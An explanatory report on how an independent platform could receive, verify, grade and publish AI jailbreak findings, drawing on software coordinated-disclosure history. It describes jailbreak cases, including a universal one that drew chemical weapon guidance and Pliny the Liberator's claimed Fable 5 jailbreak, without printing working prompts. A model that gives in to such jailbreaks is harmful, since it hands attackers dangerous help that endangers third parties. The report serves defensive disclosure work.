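# Independent public platforms for AI red-team results: how to publish findings without spreading harmful content

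## What a public platform for red-team results would do

A public platform for AI red-team results would be an independent organisation that takes in reports of ways to bypass AI models' safeguards, checks them, passes them to the developers who can fix the models, and publishes as much as is safe. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done much of this work for software flaws since 1988, but AI has no full equivalent. Outside researchers regularly get past safeguards, and developers can usually fix the problem once they hear of it. However, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Both write from experience, but from the researchers' side of the dispute. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers,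 and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the large developers before release.

### Safeguards, and how people test them

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, and developers use several together. During training, they teach the model to decline certain requests, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, detect dangerous requests and answers so that the system can block them. Developers also search past usage for patterns of misuse and act against the accounts behind them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describe much the same safeguards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, two of the strongest models of 2026. OpenAI may disable a user's account, ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones,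 according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a repost of a company statement.

Tighter safeguards can obstruct legitimate work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, and acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this would frustrate legitimate biologists. Because developers can't simply block everything near a dangerous topic, they need to know which breaches matter.

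A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so it relies on several imperfect layers of defense at once. If that is right, a public platform would continue to have new findings to publish.

Most findings come from red teaming, a practice AI companies borrowed from the military and computer security, in which a designated team attacks a plan or system to expose its weaknesses. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and three public events to describe how red teaming usually works for generative AI. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system and invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, then analyse the evidence to reduce that behaviour and test later models. In practice,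 the testers mostly write prompts, by hand or with automated tools, and adapt them to what the model does. Singh and colleagues think this is too narrow, because red teams in other fields also look at the organisation that built the system. But prompting produces the red-team findings that a platform would handle, which are documented cases of a tester making an AI system do something its developer meant to prevent.

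How much a jailbreak matters depends a good deal on its reach. A narrow jailbreak works on a few harmful requests, so an attacker who wants something else has to start again, while a universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests. Reach is a matter of degree, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scheme for rating it from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Under the scheme, a jailbreak scores zero for scope if it works for one specific action or target and nobody can adapt it, and three if it works without redesign across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. Narrow jailbreaks can still have large consequences. An alleged one led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch.

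Many flaws are transferable, meaning that a flaw in one company's system is often present in similar systems from other companies. Some researchers also call these flaws "universal", but here the word refers only to flaws that apply across many requests, not across models.

Two results from July 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to know how well a model resists jailbreaks. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. Less than three weeks later, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ranked four models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. OpenAI may have repaired its model between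 the two tests, or FAR.AI's attacks, which combined simple public techniques, may have been weaker than the institute's. A public record of when jailbreaks were discovered and repaired would help show which explanation is right.

### Flaws, hazards and incidents

People who report problems in AI systems come from several professions with overlapping vocabularies. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing systems before designing FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool. Their paper, *FLARE-AI*, defines four terms for the tool. The broadest is a flaw, which is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. A flaw need not involve malice or have harmed anyone. An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

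"Hazard" and "vulnerability" are both defined as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the first term, and security professionals use the second for threats to software. The FLARE-AI form more practically distinguishes flaws by whether they have already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use them. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before any criminal does is a flaw, which a security professional would call a vulnerability. Once someone uses it to hurt people, an incident has also occurred.

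An information hazard is true information whose spread may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A red-team finding can contain two such hazards, the method used to attack the model and the harmful answer the model gave. The method is dangerous as long as some model is vulnerable to it, but the answer, if accurate, stays dangerous even after every model has been fixed, because someone can follow a working recipe for a weapon without access to the model that wrote it.

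### What a researcher can do today

A researcher with no ties to any developer can report a universal jailbreak privately, but may get no substantive reply. When Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, he received only an automated response. Gleave has contacts at most of the large developers, and they listen to him, but they dispute how serious his findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

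Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers leave some reports unanswered because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. This is plausible, though it doesn't show why any particular report went unanswered. If a developer does nothing, its users and the public stay exposed without knowing it. Even if it fixes the flaw, competitors' models could still have it, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies share reports with each other in such cases. Researchers also take a risk, because probing for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage policies. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules, may not protect them, since developers often exclude jailbreaks from the security channels where the promise applies.

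A researcher can instead sign a confidentiality agreement and join a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both run one for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer chooses who may take part and grades submissions by a rubric that participants can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are repaired, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. Some secrecy is justified, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, because publishing a jailbreak before it is repaired could help an attacker. That reason weakens once the repair is in place, but the agreements have no end date. The researcher may get paid and the developer gets to repair the flaw, but policymakers and the public never learn how often safeguards fail. Other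 affected developers may not hear about the flaw either, because the terms don't make clear whether participants may warn them.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that a developer can do without most of these restrictions. The programme does not pay, but anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

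Posting on social media is quicker. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have jailbroken Fable 5, and published screenshots and what were supposedly the model's internal instructions. A public post brings the researcher credit and may force a fast fix. But if it includes a working method, others can try it while the developer is still working on the fix, which puts potential targets at risk until then. Some people post publicly because they dislike the confidentiality agreements. Others may not know where else to go, and Longpre and colleagues attribute some public posting to reporting channels being hard to find.

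Researchers can also keep their findings to themselves. Longpre and Appel wrote in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) that many do, because they lack legal protection and a system for passing findings on. Nobody knows how many, since unreported findings aren't recorded anywhere. Staying silent protects researchers from legal trouble, but they get no credit or payment. Every developer whose model has the flaw loses the chance to fix it, and an attacker may find the same jailbreak independently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks. They also cite Anthropic's worry that a malicious researcher without a legitimate, well-paid channel might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

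### The jobs, in order

A platform would add a fifth option. A hypothetical case illustrates how it would work. A tester finds that one jailbreak gets chemical weapons advice from two companies' models.

1. Receive. The tester sends the method and the evidence through a channel secure enough for dangerous material. The platform accepts reports from outsiders all year round, whichever company's model they concern.
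2. Verify. Staff rerun the jailbreak on the named versions of both models and count how often it works. A chemist judges whether the answers would really help anyone, since a model can write confident nonsense.
3. Grade. The platform rates the finding on a single scale for all developers. Much depends on capability gain, also called uplift: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available.
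4. Withhold. Staff divide the finding into a public record, which the platform will publish, and a withheld file, which it shows only to approved parties.
5. Notify. Both companies hear at the same time, along with any government body that needs to know. The notice starts an embargo, the period between telling the developer and publishing.
6. Pay. The tester receives a reward and, if they want it, public credit.
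7. Publish. When the embargo ends, the public record appears, with the grade and the time each company took to make its repair.

Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected developers first and the public later, on an agreed or announced date. A clearinghouse is a third party that receives findings, passes them to everyone affected, and coordinates the repair and the publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose one for jailbreaks, and Longpre and Appel proposed one for AI flaws in general.

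Real cases won't always follow this order. A universal jailbreak that yields serious weapons advice would justify warning developers before anyone had finished grading it. If the jailbreak also worked on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, warning its developer would achieve much less, because the developer can't recall or repair the copies already in use.

Existing services do parts of this. FLARE-AI helps a reporter write one report and send it to many recipients, though in July 2026 it was still a demonstration that delivered to only a few organisations, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). CERT/CC plans to bring those reports into its own process for coordinating disclosure, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The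 Frontier Model Forum's draft covers only grading. Among the newer services, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the AI security company Gray Swan comes closest. Gray Swan tests new models, runs public red-teaming competitions that have paid out over $1 million, and publishes the results by model (78 model reports by December 2026). But the tracker's main page doesn't show the dates when developers learned of a break or fixed it.

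Other efforts since August 2026 cover different subjects. SAFE, a draft exchange from an industry alliance, would take confidential reports of AI security incidents and notify the parties affected, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when SiliconANGLE (2026) covered it in August. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes the US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which coordinates repairs to software flaws that AI systems discover. Those flaws are separate from jailbreaks of the AI systems themselves. In September OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its own models. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* called it "internal and voluntary". BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* reports that more than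 400 scientists have since called for an international body to record cases of AI systems breaking out of containment, but that remains a proposal. No known service does all seven jobs.

### Checking a claim without spreading it

All seven jobs involve the same conflict. Outsiders need the exact prompts, the model version and the model's answers to check a claimed jailbreak, but an attacker could use the same material.

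Publishing the proof of a jailbreak is more dangerous when the claim is well founded, as the dispute over Pliny the Liberator's post shows. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and deliver meaningful help. Screenshots can't settle whether Pliny's attack did both. A full transcript might, but if Pliny was right, it would also give the method and its results to anyone who wanted them.

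Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tries to handle the conflict by sorting its findings. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which include universal jailbreaks and a small minority of other severe safeguard weaknesses, but not most problems with a model's behaviour. The policy also protects Transluce's freedom to publish, partly because publicity gives developers a reason to act. This seems sensible for an evaluator whose own staff produce its findings. A platform that accepts findings from strangers must also convince readers that a finding is real when it can't show them the proof.

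The platform's staff would check results on the public's behalf. They would see all the material, rerun the test and publish a verdict. Readers would then have to trust the platform instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the platform is competent and independent of the companies it judges. Gray Swan's readers already have to trust the company this way, because outsiders can't rerun its benchmarks exactly. It keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

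Keeping the withheld files is risky because attackers could steal jailbreaks that developers have not yet fixed. Longpre and colleagues warn that gathering flaw reports in one place creates a target for attackers, and they built FLARE-AI to store no reports by default. This removes the target, but it also leaves FLARE-AI with no saved prompts to retest when a developer claims, months later, to have fixed a flaw. A platform that wanted to check such claims would have to keep the prompts somewhere.

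## What software security learned about disclosing flaws

Software companies and the people who find security flaws in their products have argued for more than thirty years over when to publish them. Their compromise is coordinated disclosure, and most proposals for AI borrow from it. How much a jailbreak platform can safely borrow depends on why the compromise works for software and how closely a jailbreak resembles a software bug.

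### From secrecy to a fixed date

In November 1988 a program written by a graduate student spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. Administrators had no central place to get help, so DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded CERT/CC. The new centre received reports of flaws and passed them to the vendor, the company that makes the software. At first it told the public nothing until the vendor had a patch, new code that removes the flaw.

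Vendors had little reason to hurry under this arrangement. A patch took engineering time and amounted to an admission that the product was unsafe, while hardly anyone outside the company knew the product needed one. Researchers complained that vendors did not act on their reports. From 1993 many of them posted to Bugtraq, a mailing list that became the main venue for full disclosure, the practice of publishing everything about a flaw whether or not a patch exists. Its supporters argued that users who know about a flaw can protect themselves, for instance by turning off the affected feature, and that embarrassment makes vendors act. Vendors answered that full disclosure helped attackers who would never have found the flaw on their own.

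In 2000, CERT/CC moved to a middle position: it would give the vendor 45 days and then normally publish the flaw, whether or not a patch was ready. Governments have since written coordinated disclosure into their rules. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires medical device companies to run a disclosure programme, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires the same of software manufacturers.

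### Names, scores and payment

In the 1990s, vendors, researchers and makers of security tools often used different names for the same flaw, so readers couldn't easily tell whether two warnings were about the same one. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) to give each publicly known flaw a single number. MITRE authorises other organisations, many of them vendors, to assign numbers within their own scope, and it handles disputes. If the Apache Software Foundation rejects a report about one of its projects, for example, the researcher can appeal to MITRE. Syed and Khan (2026) emphasise in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* that assigning a number to a flaw is separate from making it public. MITRE or an authorised organisation can reserve a number for a flaw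 that is still secret.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which dates from 2005, adds a severity score from 0 to 10. Whoever scores a flaw answers a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can reach the system over a network, whether they need an account on it, whether a victim has to click on something, and how badly an attack would damage the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A company with hundreds of unpatched flaws can use the scores to decide which to deal with first. Vendors still sometimes argue for a lower score, according to Cattell and colleagues.

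Netscape offered cash for flaws in its browser in 1995, but security firms ran the first programmes to buy flaws in bulk, and used what they bought to protect their own customers. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) reports that two of these programmes, the Zero Day Initiative and iDefense, paid up to $10,000 per flaw, and that 10% of the vulnerabilities disclosed between 2000 and 2007 came through such programmes. Google began paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010, and by 2012 vendors were offering up to $60,000 for attacks on difficult targets. Confidential buyers reportedly paid as much as $250,000. Bounties therefore couldn't compete on price alone, and relied partly on researchers who wanted public credit or wanted the flaw fixed.

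Bounties also influence where researchers look. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Outside bounty hunters then had to compete with these firms' teams without access to the model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that once the project began, hunters who had previously worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, while their reports on other companies' software rose to roughly 2.5 times the earlier level. They were no less likely to be active in a given month.

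### Why a deadline works

If a researcher reports a flaw and promises to keep quiet until the vendor is ready, the vendor usually prefers to put off the fix for a month, because its engineers have other work and most of the risk falls on its customers. A month later, it has the same reasons to wait.

A publication date gives the vendor a deadline for fixing a flaw. If the vendor believes that the details will be published on day 90 whatever happens, it must either have a patch ready by then or let customers and attackers read about a flaw it hasn't fixed. Disclosure can also lower the vendor's share price. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, found an average fall of about 0.6% when a flaw became public, and a larger fall if no patch was available.

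All this depends on the vendor believing that the deadline is firm. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014 and soon had to enforce it. In January 2015 it published an unpatched flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Windows users were probably worse off for those two days. But if Google had made an exception for Microsoft, the next vendor would have had good reason to ask for one too.

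Project Zero has changed its rules several times since, mostly to reduce this kind of harm while keeping the threat of publication. In February 2015 it added 14 days of grace for vendors that were about to release a patch. In 2020 it began to wait the full 90 days even when the patch came early, so that vendors had less reason to rush out a partial fix and users had time to install the patch. Since 2021, a vendor that patches within 90 days gets another 30 before the technical details appear, while a vendor that misses the deadline gets no extra time. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline falls, but gives no technical details. An AI platform could copy this step at little risk, because the public would learn that a developer had a deadline without learning anything about the jailbreak.

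### The evidence on patches and attacks

The best-known evidence that publication speeds up repairs comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). The paper combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, and estimated that disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), put the increase at 137% and estimated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

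This is good evidence that vendors respond to publication, but nobody assigned flaws to early or late disclosure at random. A researcher may go public at once because a flaw is easy to find and attackers probably already have it, and the vendor would hurry to fix such a flaw anyway. The estimates also measure the effect of disclosure itself, whereas a deadline is meant to work through the threat of disclosure. If the threat works, the vendor patches in time and the flaw does not become public before it is patched.

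Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched flaws faster when CERT/CC had handled them. They suggest that CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and gave them useful analysis of each flaw. If that's right, a clearinghouse can speed up repairs by being a competent go-between, apart from the effect of any deadline. But CERT/CC may have taken on the flaws that vendors cared about most, which would produce the same pattern.

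Project Zero's figures come closer to measuring the threat. The team reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021, and vendors fixed 351 of them, or 93%. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Over the whole period, Linux developers took 25 days on average and Microsoft took 83. These figures are consistent with the deadline working, but every flaw in the set had a deadline, so there is nothing to compare them with, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons. Vendors probably also give more attention to a report from a famous team at Google than to one from a stranger.

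Publication also helps attackers. To measure how much, Bilge and Dumitraș used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They identified malicious files that exploited flaws with CVE numbers, then searched years of download records for each file's first appearance. For 18 flaws, attacks began before the flaw was public. Security researchers call these zero-day attacks, and they lasted 312 days on average. Dumitraș adds in *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* that the durations are lower bounds, because the first attack in the records may not have been the first in the world. Once the flaws were public, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

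Whether this is a strong argument against publishing depends on where the growth started.

Most zero-day attacks hit only a few computers, so even a modest number of copycat attacks can be many times the original number. Criminals also already had a working attack for all 18 flaws, which isn't true of most flaws that well-meaning researchers report. The study can't separate the effect of publishing a flaw from the effect of patching it, because the two often happen close together and attackers can study a patch to work out what it fixes.

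Mosk's results from Project Glasswing are more reassuring. The firms with access to Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese technology firms, which couldn't get the model, yet the number of flaws that attackers exploited didn't change. The share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch, but a share drops automatically when the total doubles and the number exploited stays the same. A large increase in public information about flaws didn't lead to a matching rise in attacks, but this is weak evidence about publishing against a vendor's wishes, because vendors had found most of the extra flaws in their own code.

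Staying silent about a flaw is safer when others are unlikely to find it. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes research by RAND, a policy research institute, on a private collection of more than 200 zero-day flaws. The flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders found about 5.7% of them per year. At that rate, someone else has only about a 1.4% chance of finding a given flaw during a 90-day wait. Other researchers have put the yearly rate at 15% to 20% for widely tested software such as browsers. Nobody knows the rate for jailbreaks, but the UK's AI Security Institute found universal ones in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, which suggests that a capable attacker could find one without a leak.

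Bilge and Dumitras's study and Mosk's were both possible because CVE gives each flaw a number and a publication date that researchers can match with records of attacks. No such list exists for jailbreaks, and until someone creates one, it will be hard to find out whether publishing jailbreaks does more good than harm.

### China's opposite design

China adopted rules in 2021 that rely on the state, rather than publicity, to press vendors to fix flaws. A vendor that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers generally may not publish details before the vendor has a fix, so a slow vendor faces no publication deadline. They also may not pass undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the vendor.

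In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool that much of the internet relies on, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told it about the flaw.

There is a reasonable case for these rules, since attackers can't copy unpublished details and a ministry can pressure a vendor that ignores bad press. Their reach is limited, though, because researchers outside China can publish a flaw in a Chinese product without the vendor's cooperation, as Mosk points out. The obvious objection is that the government receives a steady supply of unrepaired flaws that its own hackers could use. Microsoft claimed in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese state groups. The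 timing fits, but it doesn't prove that any particular flaw passed from the ministry to an attacker. An AI platform that gives governments early notice would face a milder version of this objection.

### Where jailbreaks differ from software bugs

CVE defines a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A jailbreak that produces weapons advice may do none of this. The model keeps running, nobody's data leaks, and the user gets the output they asked for. The people in danger are third parties who may never have used the model. This weakens one of the two original arguments for full disclosure, because potential victims who read about the jailbreak have nothing they can switch off to protect themselves. The other argument, that publicity puts pressure on the developer, still applies.

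A jailbreak also often has no single fix. A programmer can usually replace a faulty line of code, but an AI developer may have to retrain the model or add a classifier, and either change can block legitimate users. The developer might also block only the exact prompts in the report, leaving close variants working. This makes deadlines hard to apply, because they need a clear event that counts as the fix. Cattell and colleagues note that a flaw can return in a later version of the model, so they want the process to include keeping the evidence and retesting the flaw periodically.

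AI developers, though, can often get repairs to users more easily. A software patch protects only those who install it, and many people delay. When a developer repairs a model that runs on its own servers, every user gets the new version at once, so the extra 30 days that Project Zero allows for installation would serve little purpose. However, outsiders often can't see which version they are using and can't reproduce the problem after the repair, so they have to test it beforehand.

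Chance also makes it harder to say when a jailbreak has been fixed. A software exploit can be unreliable too, but removing the faulty code normally stops it from working, whereas a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and a repair may only make success rarer. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries $n$ times succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With a 5% success rate, 50 attempts give the attacker a 92% chance. If the developer cuts the rate to 0.5%, the chance over 50 attempts drops to 22%, but 500 attempts bring it back to 92%. The attacker now needs about ten times as many attempts, which may be enough of a repair if the developer notices and bans the account along the way. Whether the jailbreak counts as "fixed" is a judgement about how much effort an attack should require, and a platform would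 have to set a threshold before it could say that a developer had met a deadline.

Attacks that transfer between models have a closer precedent, because software vendors often share components. When Log4Shell appeared, Apache could repair the logging tool and everyone else could install the new version. But two models that are vulnerable to the same jailbreak may have no component in common, so each developer has to devise its own repair. The nearest match in computing is probably Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processors from several manufacturers. Researchers at Project Zero reported them in June 2017, and the companies planned to disclose them together in January 2018, far beyond the usual 90 days. The news came out several days early because outsiders had started to guess what the flaws were from the visible repair work. A platform should expect similar leaks if it waits for the slowest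 developer, but publishing sooner would expose that developer's model.

Security researchers can usually prove that a software flaw is real without causing harm. By convention, a demonstration attack might open the calculator on the victim's computer, which shows that the attacker could have run any program. Jailbreak testers have no equally convincing harmless demonstration, because the evidence that a model gave dangerous help is the help itself. The software security practice of publishing full technical details after a patch therefore can't extend to the model's answers.

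The deadline is much less effective for open-weight models, because developers can't repair the copies already in use, however much publicity a flaw gets. Old routers and other devices that no longer receive updates pose a similar problem. But publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model may add little danger if it works only on that model, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Publishing it is much more dangerous if the same method also works on a stronger model that isn't open.

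### A separate process for AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues conclude from differences like these that AI needs its own process, which they call coordinated flaw disclosure. It would cover a broad range of problems, including bias. Their main worry is how to judge reports about statistical systems, which are expected to make some errors. Any spam filter will miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is nearly worthless, while a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. Some failures are so bad that a single case should count. Existing disclosure rules offer little help in telling these apart, and the CVE system has struggled with the few cases so far. When researchers found a way past Cylance's machine learning malware detector, CERT/CC published a note about it, but the flaw never got a CVE number.

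Under their proposal, each developer publishes a model card, which states what the system is for and which known problems the developer doesn't intend to fix. A flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside that stated intent and scope, a narrower definition than the one in FLARE-AI. Someone who finds a flaw submits example inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The developer checks that the examples are real and decides whether they violate the card. If it rejects the report for any reason, the submitter can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators.

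The panel exists because neither side is a reliable judge. A submitter can pick unrepresentative examples, and a developer can dismiss a sound report by citing internal data that nobody else can see. The adjudicators can ask for that data, examine it in confidence and rule on whether the flaw is real. This process would suit the dispute over Pliny the Liberator's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, because a panel could have read the full transcript and announced a verdict without publishing the transcript.

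Cattell and colleagues admit that taking the final decision away from the vendor is a significant departure from how vendors assign CVE numbers, and expect an argument about it. A developer could fairly object that outsiders understand its system less well than its engineers do. I think the model card is the more serious weakness.

A developer that writes its own card can declare awkward problems out of scope. Cattell and colleagues cite Mistral, whose card for a base model was too sparse to support a process like this one. They propose a clause that brings any common use of a model into scope, even one the developer never planned for, but they don't specify how common a use must be. For jailbreaks, a platform could avoid this difficulty by applying one standard to every developer, as CVE does with its definition of a vulnerability.

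The appeal also starts only when the developer rejects a report. Barton-Cooper got an automated reply from xAI and then nothing, so under these rules he would have had no decision to appeal. A platform could fix this by treating silence as a rejection after a set number of days. Even then, the panel could only recognise the flaw. Cattell and colleagues leave implementation to the vendors and assume that vendors will want to hear about problems, which is much more optimistic than the history of software disclosure justifies.

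They planned a trial at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, with detailed model cards, statistically valid reports and independent adjudicators, and intended to publish all the data. Publishing everything may be fine for evidence of bias but would be reckless for working jailbreaks. At the event, 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged their submissions and awarded prizes. The trial showed that many outsiders could file structured reports about a model, but it was a poor test of whether a developer would accept an independent panel's ruling against it.

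## Existing and proposed platforms compared

Platforms for AI flaws differ mainly in what they store, what they show the public, who can hold back publication and who pays. These choices limit each other. A service that keeps no reports can't later publish a record of them, and a company that sells early access to unpublished findings has less to sell once it publishes. Each existing service does a narrow job. The proposed platforms are more ambitious, and they differ most on who should decide when the public hears of a flaw.

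### Passing reports on

FLARE-AI is a service for preparing and sending flaw reports. The reporter fills in a form, and the software turns the answers into a file that other organisations' systems can read automatically. If the report names a model, FLARE-AI suggests that model's developer as a recipient, along with any coordinators, security agencies and databases that seem relevant. The reporter chooses who should get the report, or downloads the file and handles it alone. The server keeps no copy by default. FLARE-AI publishes nothing itself, so the public hears about a flaw only if the reporter or a recipient publishes it.

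This could save reporters a lot of work. A flaw that transfers between models may concern a dozen organisations, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative estimates that filling in all their forms could take a day or more.

But a report only helps if the recipient acts on it, and many AI companies have policies that rule out jailbreak reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 27% of vendors accept jailbreak reports and 44% don't mention AI in their policies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI explicitly exclude jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. FLARE-AI could deliver a report to these companies, but it couldn't require them to act on it.

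CERT/CC provides the staff that FLARE-AI lacks. FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the online system in which CERT/CC manages its cases. According to Carnegie Mellon University, staff from CERT/CC and a sister team for AI security will review a report once it arrives there and, if it seems serious enough, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also check whether other vendors' products share the weakness, which a lone reporter seldom has the time or access to do.

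At the end of a case, CERT/CC can issue a CVE number and a vulnerability note (a public notice about the flaw). The note is probably more useful for red-team findings, because many jailbreaks, like the flaw in Cylance's malware detector, may never get a CVE number.

A report to CERT/CC won't necessarily prompt action from the US government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates civilian cyber defence, is moving its cases to a separate system, VINCE-NT. After 17 November 2026, CISA will accept vulnerability reports only through that system, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. FLARE-AI would presumably need a second connection to reach VINCE-NT.

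### Buying findings and selling early access

Mozilla runs 0DIN, a bug bounty that pays researchers for flaws in any widely used AI model. A researcher can start with a short abstract, and staff reply within three business days to say whether the flaw is in scope and roughly how much they might pay for it. The researcher then sends the full details, which 0DIN tries to validate within two weeks. If the flaw is confirmed, 0DIN and the researcher agree on a contract. 0DIN contacts the model's developer only after that, with an overview, and the developer can opt in to receive the full report. The developer could therefore first hear of a serious jailbreak more than two weeks after 0DIN did.

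0DIN has one rule for publishing flaws in applications and another for flaws in models. If a flaw lets an attacker make an application do something unauthorised, such as leak a user's data, 0DIN gives the company up to 120 days to repair it before publishing. If 0DIN can't reach the company after three attempts over two weeks, it publishes within 30 days. Flaws in the models themselves, including jailbreaks, have no deadline. 0DIN publishes them once it decides, in its "sole discretion", that they no longer materially affect mainstream models.

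Project Zero publishes a software flaw on day 90 even if the vendor ignores it, but under 0DIN's rule for models, an AI developer that ignores 0DIN may keep its flaw secret for as long as the model remains in wide use. If a jailbreak works on several mainstream models, one slow developer can delay publication for all of them. The researcher has to wait too, because a contract with 0DIN requires confidentiality until the publication date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to developers' own bounty agreements for much the same reason.

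0DIN could follow the idea behind Project Zero's 2025 trial while keeping the jailbreak method secret. After a fixed period, it could announce that a named model had an unrepaired jailbreak of a given severity.

0DIN currently keeps most findings hidden. Its *Public Disclosures* counted 92 public entries and 790 hidden ones, so outsiders could read about one in ten. A public entry contains a short description of the flaw and a severity rating. Paying customers get what 0DIN advertises as "hundreds of days of early access". On 0DIN's subscription feed, users of the free plan see basic information about reports, while only paying users see the prompts and the models' responses.

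0DIN previously advertised a 120-day disclosure timeline, with each flaw kept confidential for the first 119 days. It had documented about 719 flaws at the time. Hundreds of days of early access are hard to reconcile with that timeline and fit the current rule for models better. Some of the hidden entries are presumably recent, so the number of hidden entries alone doesn't show how long a typical finding stays secret.

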